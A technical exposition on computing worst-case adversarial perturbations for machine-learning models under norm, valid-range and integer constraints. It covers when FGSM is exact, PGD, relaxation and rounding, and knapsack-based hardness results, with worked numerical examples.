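# Computing worst-case adversarial perturbations under norm and integer constraints

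## What is a worst-case perturbation, and why must its entries sometimes be integers?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the data of a machine-learning model, chosen by an attacker to do as much damage as possible. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model mistake one object for another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as worst-case perturbations. They changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a perturbation no larger than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Computing a worst-case perturbation exactly is an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the most harmful change that the rules allow. The rules usually include a norm budget, which limits the size of the change, and often an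 integer constraint, which requires every entry of the change to be a whole number of fixed steps.

A model here is a function with fixed parameters. It takes a list of n numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score for each possible label. Its decision is the label with the highest score. The loss L(x) is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label. It is low when the model is confidently right and high when it is confidently wrong. The gradient g of the loss has one entry for each entry of x, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises when xᵢ increases slightly and the other entries stay fixed. A perturbation d is a list of n numbers that the attacker adds to x. When d is small, the loss at x + d is close to the linearised loss L(x) + g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ. The attacks on images below raise the loss by changing the data, rather than lowering it by changing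 the parameters as training does.

The problem is then to choose d so as to maximise L(x + d), subject to three conditions:

- norm budget: ‖d‖ ≤ ε, for some chosen norm and limit ε;
- valid range: every entry of x + d lies between the lowest and highest value that the data can take, for instance 0 and 1;
- integer constraint: every entry of d is one of 0, ±s, ±2s, and so on, for a fixed step s.

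*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem, without the integer constraint, the max-loss form. The same problem is the inner maximisation in the training method of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after an attacker has maximised it.

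A related problem is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision, so the norm becomes the objective and the wrong decision becomes the constraint. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed this problem for a chosen wrong label and images with pixel values between 0 and 1, called exact computation hard, and computed an approximation instead. A perturbation with a higher loss does not always change the decision when one with a lower loss does. Suppose there are three labels and the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the true label. A perturbation that leaves the true label at 0.40 and the others at 0.30 each has a higher loss than one that leaves the true label at 0.45 and another at 0.50, but only the second changes the decision. This mismatch disappears if the loss is the margin, meaning the highest wrong-label score minus the true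 label's score. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision then equals the smallest budget at which the maximum margin reaches zero, so a solver for the budgeted problem can find it by trying larger and smaller budgets.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Four norms are in common use. On the vector (3, −4, 0) they give the following values:

- ℓ0, the number of non-zero entries, is 2. (It is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)
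- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute entries, is 3 + 4 = 7.
- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length, is √(9 + 16) = 5.
- ℓ∞, the largest absolute entry, is 4.

An ℓ∞ budget lets every entry change by the full limit at the same time, whereas an ℓ0 or ℓ2 budget sets one limit that all the entries share. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and noted that no such distance perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

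The choice of norm matters much less when every entry of d must be −1, 0 or 1. If d has k non-zero entries, its ℓ0 norm is k, its ℓ1 norm is k and its ℓ2 norm is √k, because 1 and −1 both have absolute value 1 and square 1. So an ℓ0 budget of 2, an ℓ1 budget of 2 and an ℓ2 budget of √2 all allow the same perturbations, those with at most two non-zero entries. The ℓ∞ norm is 1 for any non-zero d, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1 allows every perturbation and a smaller one allows only the zero vector. The ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets are no longer equivalent if entries can be 2. For example, (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same ℓ1 norm but different ℓ0 and ℓ2 norms.

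### Where the integers come from

Digital images are the most familiar source of integer constraints. An 8-bit image stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255, so the step s is 1/255. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the format discards any finer detail. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 leaves at most 17 possible values for each entry of d, from −8 to 8 steps, and fewer for a pixel already close to black or white. Carlini and Wagner solved the problem with continuous pixel values, then rounded each to the nearest whole level. They observed that earlier work had mostly ignored the integer constraint, which seldom mattered for the large perturbations used then (a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels) but did matter for their much smaller ones. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) studies how converting a real-valued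 adversarial image to whole levels can change it enough that the attack fails.

Other data record only whether something is present. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a program file by a vector x of zeros and ones, one entry per feature. An attacker who wants the malware to keep working may add absent features but may not remove present ones, so each entry of the perturbation d can be 0 or 1 where x has a 0, but must be 0 where x has a 1. The number of allowed versions of a file, including the original, is 2 to the power of the number of absent features, so a file with vector (1, 0, 0) has four. The problem has no norm budget; the perturbation is limited by the need to preserve the program's function. Rounding a present-or-absent feature can move it by half of its range, compared with at most about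 0.002 of the range when rounding a pixel to the nearest level.

In a third group of problems, the integers count how often a model uses each data point. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) considers a statistician who updates a prior belief using n observations, and an attacker who tampers with the observations beforehand. The attacker gives each observation an integer weight, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a larger integer k makes it appear k times. The perturbation is the difference between the vector of weights and a vector of ones. Its ℓ1 norm, which is the total number of deletions and extra copies, may not exceed a limit B, and no weight may exceed a second limit L. Instead of targeting a classifier's loss, the attacker minimizes the distance between the statistician's resulting belief and a belief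 of the attacker's choosing. The worst case is therefore the perturbation that is best for the attacker, whether that means maximizing or minimizing the objective. The formulas would also accept fractional weights, but a real dataset cannot contain 0.4 of an observation.

### An example with three entries

Suppose the gradient is (5, −4, 1), each entry of d is −1, 0 or 1, and x is far enough from the ends of its range that every such change is valid. The linearised loss then rises by 5d₁ − 4d₂ + d₃, and there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 candidates for d to compare.

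| Non-zero entries | Number of candidates | Best d | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | (1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | (1, −1, 0) | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | (1, −1, 1) | 10 |

Without a limit on the number of changes, the optimum is 10, and the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, would also return 10. With at most two changes, the optimum is 9.

The same enumeration for a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 3⁷⁸⁴ candidates, or about 10³⁷⁴, too many for any computer to check. That number alone doesn't prove the problem is hard. When the objective is linear, each entry contributes separately, so the attacker can keep the largest contributions without checking every candidate. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on what happens to the others, so this shortcut doesn't work.

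### Hardness, relaxation and rounding

Complexity theory makes the distinction precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP contains those for which they can at least check a proposed solution. Chekuri (2026) remarks in the lecture notes *Approximation Algorithms* that there is good reason to believe the two classes differ. Goemans, Immorlica and Taghdiri (2001), in *Advanced Algorithms*, define an optimisation problem as NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for its exact optimum would imply P = NP. The term describes a whole family of instances, which can still include small ones that a person can solve by hand, like the table above, and large ones with a convenient structure.

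The usual response to an NP-hard problem is to solve a relaxation, an easier version that drops or loosens some of the constraints. Most often the integer constraint is dropped, so that an entry may take any value between −1 and 1. Every perturbation that was allowed before is still allowed, so the maximum cannot fall. In the three-entry example with at most two changes, writing the limit as an ℓ1 budget of 2 and then dropping the integer constraint gives a relaxed optimum of 9, the true value. Writing it as an ℓ2 budget of √2 gives about 9.12, at roughly (1, −0.97, 0.24). The integer problem is the same in both cases, but the ℓ1 relaxation is tighter. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, a tutorial on problems that mix integer and continuous variables, Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider tightness a better guide to an instance's difficulty than its number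 of variables or constraints.

The relaxed solution is then rounded to integers. Here the nearest integers to (1, −0.97, 0.24) are (1, −1, 0), which is the optimum. But rounding can also exceed the budget. The point (0.8, −0.8, 0.8) is within the ℓ2 budget of √2, but its nearest integers are (1, −1, 1), which make three changes where only two are allowed. A rounding rule therefore has to take into account the budget as well as the distance.

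Two ratios compare the results of this approach with the true optimum. The integrality gap is the optimum of the relaxation divided by the optimum over integer points. In the ℓ2 version above it is 9.12/9, or about 1.01, though authors often quote its worst value over all instances. The approximation ratio describes what an algorithm guarantees. In Chekuri's convention for maximisation it is at most 1, and a ratio of 0.5 guarantees at least half of the true optimum on every instance, so good results on a thousand test images don't establish an approximation ratio for an attack. Adding a constant to the loss changes both ratios without changing the problem. For perturbations it is therefore sensible to apply them to the rise in loss, L(x + d) − L(x), whose maximum is never negative because d = 0 is always allowed.

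Goemans and colleagues illustrate these ideas with vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest nodes in a network so that every link touches at least one chosen node. Because this is a minimisation problem, the relaxation can underestimate the true minimum. In a network of five nodes, all linked to each other, the minimum is 4, but the relaxation gives 2.5 by assigning each node a value of one half. Rounding every value of at least one half up to 1 selects all five nodes, one more than necessary. Goemans and colleagues prove that, in any network, this rounding never selects more than twice the minimum number of nodes.

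### Bounds from both sides

The loss from any perturbation that satisfies the constraints is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the optimum of a relaxation is an upper bound. In the example with two changes, suppose we have found only (1, 0, 1), which raises the linearised loss by 6. The ℓ2 relaxation gives an upper bound of 9.12, so the optimum is between 6 and 9.12. If we then find (1, −1, 0), which raises the linearised loss by 9, the interval shrinks to between 9 and 9.12. Because the gradient and the perturbation have whole-number entries, the increase must also be a whole number, so we know the optimum is 9 without checking the other candidates.

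The upper bound is valid only if the relaxation is solved to its optimum or that optimum is itself bounded from above. For a neural network, the loss still has many local maxima after the integer constraint is dropped, so a gradient-based search gives only a lower bound for the relaxed problem. Rounding the perturbation it finds to integers then gives a lower bound for the original problem. A true upper bound requires relaxing the network as well.

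In the twin problem, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the answer instead of a lower bound. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated this size, which made networks look more robust than they were.

Researchers disagree about how far a lower bound can be trusted on its own. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the most damaging example. But they tested projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that first-order methods, which use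 only gradients, would not find much better maxima, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks could exist. Liang and colleagues have less confidence in searches as they are run in practice. On images from two standard datasets, they ran the attacks in AutoAttack, a widely used testing package, beyond its default number of steps and found that the default often ended the search before it reached the best value.

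## When does the fast gradient sign method give the exact answer?

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) exactly maximises the linearised loss of any model. For some models, it also exactly maximises the loss itself. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as a way to produce adversarial images with little computation, and Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

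### Deriving the method

The first term of the linearised loss, L(x), does not depend on d, so the attacker only has to maximise the linear gain, g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ. An ℓ∞ budget of ε requires −ε ≤ dᵢ ≤ ε for every i. The objective and the constraints are all linear, so the problem is a linear program (LP).

No constraint links one entry to another, so the LP splits into n problems with one unknown each: maximise gᵢdᵢ with dᵢ between −ε and ε. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. If gᵢ is zero, every choice is equally good, and *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) follows the usual convention of leaving such an entry unchanged. The solution is therefore

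d = ε sign(g), with a linear gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The allowed perturbations form a cube with sides of length 2ε, and when no gᵢ is zero the solution is one of its vertices. Every entry then moves by ε, however small its gradient. The only step that takes much computation is finding the gradient, which requires one backward pass through the network.

The gain is also ε times n times the average size of a gradient entry. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so changes too small to see individually can add up to a large change in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain adversarial examples. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

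### Other norms

For any norm, the dual norm of g is the largest value of g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ over all d with norm at most 1, so the largest linear gain under a budget of ε is ε times the dual norm of g. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, as derived above, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) applies the same calculation to training and shows that moving every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient, is steepest descent under the ℓ∞ norm.

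Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, give one formula for the whole family of ℓp norms, in which the size of d is the p-th root of |d₁|ᵖ + … + |dₙ|ᵖ. With q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, and with the sign that suits a maximisation, the best perturbation is

dᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

For p = ∞, q is 1, the power is zero and the formula reduces to FGSM. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the largest gradient entry takes over. At p = 1 the attacker spends the whole budget on that entry. With the gradient (5, −4, 1) and a budget of 1, the three solutions are:

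| Norm | Best d | Linear gain |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 10 |
| ℓ2 | (0.77, −0.62, 0.15) | 6.48 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0) | 5 |

A budget of 1 allows a much wider range of perturbations under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1, so these gains can't be used to rank the norms. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried to make the budgets comparable when they attacked neural networks that play Atari games. They set the ℓ2 budget to ε√n and the ℓ1 budget to εn, which are the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of a vector with n entries all equal to ε. The ℓ1 attack did the most damage. But every perturbation that satisfies the ℓ∞ budget also satisfies these ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, so some of the ℓ1 attack's advantage may come from having more options.

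### Adding the integer constraint

When the integer constraint applies with step s and x already lies on the grid, each entry can still be chosen independently under an ℓ∞ budget. It can move by at most k steps in either direction, where k is ε/s rounded down. A linear function over this range is largest at one of the ends, so the exact solution is FGSM with budget ks in place of ε.

A budget of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale is 7.65 grey levels, so each entry moves by 7. This reduces the linear gain by 0.65/7.65, or 8.5%, whatever the gradient. Rounding to the nearest level would give 8 and exceed the budget. A budget of 8/255 is a whole number of grey levels, so the linear gain is not reduced. If the budget is below one grey level, the only allowed perturbation is zero. Huang and colleagues used such a budget, ε = 0.001, which is about a quarter of a grey level, and FGSM often cut a network's game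 score by half or more. They note that the attacked images become indistinguishable from the originals in 8-bit encoding. An attacker who had to supply 8-bit images therefore could not have carried out this attack.

A limit on the number of changes leads to a different rule. Suppose each entry of d is −1, 0 or 1, and at most B entries are non-zero. Moving entry i in the direction of its gradient adds |gᵢ| to the linearised loss and uses one unit of the budget B. The attacker should therefore move the B entries with the largest gradient magnitudes, each by one unit in the direction of its gradient's sign. This top-B rule is exact because, if a perturbation uses a smaller entry in place of one of the B largest, swapping the two never lowers the gain. For the gradient (5, −4, 1) and B = 2, the rule selects the entries with 5 and −4 and gives the gain of 9 that enumeration found. Sorting the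 entries by magnitude takes on the order of n log n operations. The swap argument requires every change to use the same amount of the budget; when the amounts differ, even a linear problem can be hard.

### Why relaxing the limit on changes costs nothing

The top-B problem is also an LP in disguise. It never pays to move against the gradient, so we can write dᵢ = uᵢ sign(gᵢ) and let uᵢ measure how far entry i moves. Dropping the integer constraint gives the relaxation

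maximise |g₁|u₁ + … + |gₙ|uₙ, subject to u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ B and 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1.

Fractional values such as uᵢ = 0.4 now satisfy the constraints, but they cannot raise the optimum because of a property of the constraint matrix, the table of coefficients that multiply the unknowns. The row for the shared budget is all ones. Every other row sets an upper or lower limit on a single uᵢ, so it has one entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.

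A matrix is totally unimodular if each of its square submatrices has determinant −1, 0 or 1. This one is, as we can show by expanding the determinant of any square submatrix. If the submatrix has only one row, its determinant is a single coefficient, which is −1, 0 or 1. Otherwise, at least one row comes from a limit on a single uᵢ and has at most one non-zero entry. Expanding along that row gives zero or, up to sign, the determinant of a smaller submatrix. Repeating this step eventually gives zero or leaves a single coefficient.

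At a vertex of the allowed set, n constraints hold with equality and determine u₁, …, uₙ. Cramer's rule expresses each uᵢ as a ratio of two determinants. The numerator is an integer because the coefficients and the limits (B, 1 and 0) are all integers. The denominator is 1 or −1 because the matrix is totally unimodular and the n equations have a unique solution. Every vertex is therefore an integer point. An LP over a bounded set has an optimal vertex, so the relaxation has the same optimum as the integer problem, and its integrality gap is 1. This is why the ℓ1 relaxation of the three-entry example gave the true value of 9. The allowed set of the ℓ2 relaxation has a curved boundary, and its optimum of 9.12 lies on the curved part, away from any integer point.

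The proof still works if entries can move by several steps, since that only replaces the upper limit of 1 with another whole number. B must be a whole number too, so a budget of 2.5 changes has to be rounded down first. When gradient entries tie, a fractional point can have the same gain as an integer one, as (1, ½, ½) and (1, 1, 0) do for the gradient (5, 4, 4) and B = 2. An LP solver that travels through the interior may return the fractional point, but one that moves from vertex to vertex will end at an integer solution, and so will sorting.

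### Staying within the valid range

So far x + d could take any value. If every entry must stay between 0 and 1, the exact solution changes in a different way for each norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, we can still choose each dᵢ separately, now from the interval between max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). The best choice is again an end of the interval, so clipping the FGSM result to the valid range gives the exact solution. For 8-bit images, if ε is a whole number of grey levels, the ends of each interval are too, so the clipped result is also the exact integer solution.

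Clipping is no longer enough under an ℓ1 budget, because it leaves part of the budget unused. Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* that the attacker should take the entries in decreasing order of gradient magnitude and push each to the end of its range until the budget runs out. The last entry changed gets whatever budget remains. If the budget and the pixel values are whole numbers of grey levels, every entry of this solution is too.

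Under an ℓ2 budget, the solution is λg with each entry clipped to its range, for some scale factor λ. When clipping shrinks some entries, λ must grow until the others use up the rest of the budget. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, find λ by sorting the values it takes when each entry reaches its limit. Their algorithm finds the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision, but the budgeted problem has a solution of the same form. They give a running time of O(n log n) for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

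For example, suppose the gradient is (5, −4, 1), the data is x = (0.7, 0.4, 0.5) and the budget is 0.5. The entries can move up by 0.3, down by 0.4 and up by 0.5, respectively, before they reach the ends of the range.

| Norm | Gain from solving without the range, then clipping | Exact d | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3.60 | (0.3, −0.4, 0.5) | 3.60 |
| ℓ2 | 2.81 | (0.3, −0.39, 0.10) | 3.15 |
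| ℓ1 | 1.50 | (0.3, −0.2, 0) | 2.30 |

The range also affects how many entries an ℓ1 attack changes. Without it, the best perturbation always changes a single entry. Croce and Hein consider an ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images with 3,072 values each. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an entry can move by 0.5 on average, so the budget is enough to change about 24 entries. Their exact formula gives an expected number slightly above twice the budget.

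### Using the sign direction under an ℓ2 budget

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget could keep the sign direction and scale it to fit, using d = (ε/√n) sign(g). If no gradient entry is zero, the linear gain is ε‖g‖₁/√n. The best possible gain is ε‖g‖₂, so the sign direction earns the fraction

‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂).

If all 100 entries of a gradient have magnitude 1, the fraction ‖g‖₁/(√n‖g‖₂) is 100/(10 × 10) = 1, and the attacker loses nothing. If one entry has magnitude 1 and the other 99 are tiny but not zero, both norms are close to 1 and the fraction is about 1/10, because 99% of the squared budget goes to entries that barely affect the loss. If those 99 entries were exactly zero, their signs would also be zero and the attacker would lose nothing, so n counts only the non-zero entries. The fraction is 0.89 for (5, −4, 1) and about 0.80 for a long gradient with normally distributed entries centred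 on zero.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) derives this fraction as the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign, and argues that the mismatch can make sign-based attacks suboptimal even under an ℓ∞ budget. A single full-budget step cannot be suboptimal for the linearised loss, because ε sign(g) already attains the maximum. An attack that takes many small steps can be, because its early steps are well within the budget and could be larger in the entries where the gradient is largest. The paper's alternative rescales the gradient to the ℓ2 length of the sign vector and then clips the result to the budget. In untargeted attacks on models the attacker could not inspect, it outperformed sign-based methods by 9.5% on average. Those tests measured how well a perturbation transfers to other models, not how close it comes to the worst case for the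 model used to compute it.

### Models for which the answer is exact

Consider a linear model with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Suppose the loss depends only on m = y × score and falls as m rises. Logistic regression, with the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is the standard example. The attacker maximizes the loss by minimizing m, which is linear in the perturbation d. The best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget is −εy sign(w), which lowers m by ε‖w‖₁. The gradient of the loss is a positive number times −yw, so FGSM returns the same perturbation. This holds for any ε, however sharply the loss curves, because the curvature affects how much the loss rises but not which d is best. For the same reason, the solution stays exact after clipping to the valid range and rounding the budget down to whole steps.

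Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, conclude that the stronger attacks from deep learning do no better than FGSM on linear models. They allow losses that are flat over some range of m as well as losses that always decrease. Where the loss is flat, its gradient is zero and FGSM would not change the input, so the attacker has to take the signs from w instead.

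For squared error, (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − y)² with a numerical target y, *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) shows that the worst-case perturbation is ε sign(error) sign(w), where the error is the prediction minus the target. This is again the FGSM perturbation. Squared error falls and then rises as the prediction increases, but the attacker can push the prediction equally far in either direction, so the best attack enlarges the existing error. This argument fails when the valid pixel range lets the attacker push the prediction further in one direction than the other. For example, with a single pixel x = 0.95, w = 1, a target of 0.9 and a budget of ε = 0.3, FGSM raises the pixel and clips it at 1, which gives a squared error of 0.01. Lowering the pixel to 0.65 gives 0.0625.

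With more than two labels, FGSM can fail even for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of all the labels. Suppose a model gives the true label a probability of 0.5, label A 0.1 and label B 0.4, and the attacker can turn one mid-grey pixel black or white. Relative to the true label's score, A's score rises by 20 per unit of brightness and B's falls by 6. The gradient of the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, is 0.1 × 20 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4. FGSM therefore makes the pixel black, which raises the loss from 0.69 to 2.84, but making it white would have raised the loss to 8.39. If the loss is the margin, the attacker can avoid this mistake by solving one linear problem for each wrong label and keeping the best result.

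Many neural networks are piecewise linear. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* notes that a network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, equals its linearisation in a region around the starting point. If that region contains the whole cube of allowed perturbations, the one-problem-per-label method is also exact for the margin. For smooth curved losses, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that FGSM falls short of the maximum by an amount of order ε².

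### The original experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of those perturbed with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. FGSM is exact for this linear, two-label model, so no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget could have raised the loss further on any image.

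Their other results come from models for which FGSM is only an approximation:

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% |

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on both clean and FGSM images. This reduced its error rate under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%. These error rates are only lower bounds on the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as support for their linear explanation, though Balda and colleagues note that later work has challenged it. The figures describe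 small models from 2014 and are now of historical interest.

### Projected gradient descent as repeated linearisation

When the loss curves, its gradient at x can be a poor guide to the far side of the cube. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by linearising again after every small move. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, write it in a form that covers every norm. Each round has three steps:

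1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
2. Find the perturbation of size at most α that maximises the linearised loss, and add it. Here α is a step size smaller than ε.
3. Project the result, meaning replace it with the nearest point that satisfies both the budget and the valid range.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, step 2 is FGSM with α in place of ε, and step 3 clips each entry. FGSM is a single round with α = ε. If ε, α and all the pixel values are whole grey levels and the attack starts at x, every iterate is a valid 8-bit image. A random starting point or a step smaller than one level usually produces pixel values that aren't whole grey levels.

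On logistic regression, the gradient signs never change, so PGD ends at the same corner of the cube that FGSM reaches in one step. On neural networks, their endpoints can be far apart. Mądry and colleagues found damaging perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at x, meaning that the linearised loss at x decreases along them. They also found that perturbations aligned less with the gradient direction as the budget grew. PGD can reach such points because it recomputes the gradient at each step, but solving each linear problem exactly does not guarantee the best endpoint.

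Step 3 also has to be exact. Croce and Hein show that two earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected onto the ℓ1 budget and then clipped to the valid range, so they could not reach some allowed perturbations. The exact projection takes about the same time, and in their tests on CIFAR-10 it gave a higher loss in almost all cases. But they deliberately made step 2 inexact, because the exact ℓ1 step changes only about 24 of the 3,072 entries, which is too slow for an attack limited to 100 rounds. Their version starts by changing a fifth of the entries and reduces the number as the search converges.

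## When do integer entries make even a linear problem hard?

The top-B rule is exact because every change uses the same amount of the budget. In practice, some changes use more than others. Consider a spam filter based on naive Bayes, a method that treats words as statistically independent within spam and within legitimate mail. Its spam score is a sum with one term per word, so adding or removing word i lowers the score by a fixed amount vᵢ, regardless of changes to the other words. Each change also uses an amount cᵢ of the spammer's budget. Rewording a greeting uses little, but removing the product's name uses more because it makes the message less useful to the spammer.

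Suppose three changes have gains (8, 5, 5) and costs (3, 2, 2), and the budget is 4. The first change has both the largest gain and the largest gain per unit of cost, about 2.67 compared with 2.5. But choosing it leaves only one unit of the budget, too little for either of the others, so the total gain is 8. The other two changes together cost exactly 4 and gain 10, which is the optimum. Every formula in this problem is linear, but the problem is difficult because each change, such as a spammer removing a word, must be made completely or not at all.

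### The reduction from the knapsack problem

The spammer is solving a 0-1 knapsack problem. Given n items with values vᵢ and weights wᵢ, the general task is to choose items that maximize total value while keeping total weight at most W. Voráček and Hein (2022) recall in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* that deciding whether some selection has value at least P and weight at most W is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is both in NP and NP-hard.

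To prove that linear attacks are hard, we have to turn every knapsack instance into an attack. An ordinary ℓ1 budget is enough if different entries can have different step lengths, as they do when features have different units:

1. Start all n entries of the data at 0, and let entry i take only the values 0 and wᵢ.
2. Choose a linear loss whose gradient is gᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ.
3. Set the ℓ1 budget to W.

Every allowed perturbation then has the form dᵢ = wᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is 0 or 1. Its ℓ1 norm is w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, the weight of the selected items. Its linear gain is g₁w₁u₁ + … + gₙwₙuₙ = v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ, their value, so the best perturbation gives the best selection. Since the translation takes only n divisions, a polynomial-time algorithm for the attack would also solve the knapsack problem in polynomial time and imply P = NP.

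Under an ℓ2 budget, the same construction works with steps of √wᵢ and a budget of √W, because the squared norm is then the sum of the chosen weights. It fails under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each change separately, so the attacker makes every change whose step is within the limit.

The problem can be hard even when every gradient entry is 1, which happens when each item's value equals its weight. All entries are then equally useful per unit of budget, but the attacker still has to work out which steps to combine. The gain can reach the budget W only if some of the steps add up to exactly W, and deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-hard. With steps of 3, 5 and 6 and a budget of 10, for example, the best gain is 9.

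The problem is easy when every change gains the attacker the same amount, even if some changes use more of the budget than others. The attacker can start with the changes that use the least, because if any solution makes m changes, the m smallest use no more budget. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use this rule for networks that label every pixel of an image, for instance as road or pedestrian. They build networks whose output can move at most L times as far as the input, so an ℓ2 budget of ε on the input becomes a budget of Lε on the output. The amount of the squared output budget needed to make a pixel's label wrong depends on the gap between the correct label's score and the runner-up's. Each wrong label counts as one, so choosing the pixels that need the least budget first solves this knapsack problem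 exactly.

On street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with ε = 0.1, the method guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 81.8% and took about 0.1 seconds per image. The true worst case may be less severe, because there may be no allowed input that produces the chosen change in the network's output. In tests on photographs of pets, the gap between the guarantee and the damage done by actual attacks widened as the budget grew. If mislabelling a pedestrian pixel counted for more than mislabelling a sky pixel, the gains would differ and the rule would no longer be exact.

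### How much rounding can lose

The relaxation of the knapsack problem is

maximise v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ, subject to c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ ≤ B and 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1.

A greedy algorithm solves the relaxation. It takes entries in decreasing order of gain per unit of budget until one no longer fits, then takes as much of that entry as the remaining budget allows. In the spam example, it takes the whole first change and half of the second, for a relaxed optimum of 8 + 2.5 = 10.5. Rounding the half down gives 8, rounding it up exceeds the budget, and the true integer optimum is 10. The proof of total unimodularity no longer applies because the budget row contains coefficients such as 3 and 2 instead of ones.

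Even so, the relaxation has an optimal solution with at most one fractional entry. Some optimal solution is a vertex of the allowed set, where n independent constraints hold with equality. At most one of these is the shared budget, so at least n − 1 are limits on single entries, each fixing a different uᵢ at 0 or 1.

Rounding that entry down keeps the perturbation within the budget and loses less than the entry's full gain. The relaxed optimum is at least as large as the true one, so the rounded solution also falls short of the true optimum by less than that gain. If no single change contributes more than 1% of the relaxed optimum, rounding down achieves more than 99% of the true optimum. Rounding therefore has little effect on an attack made up of thousands of small changes.

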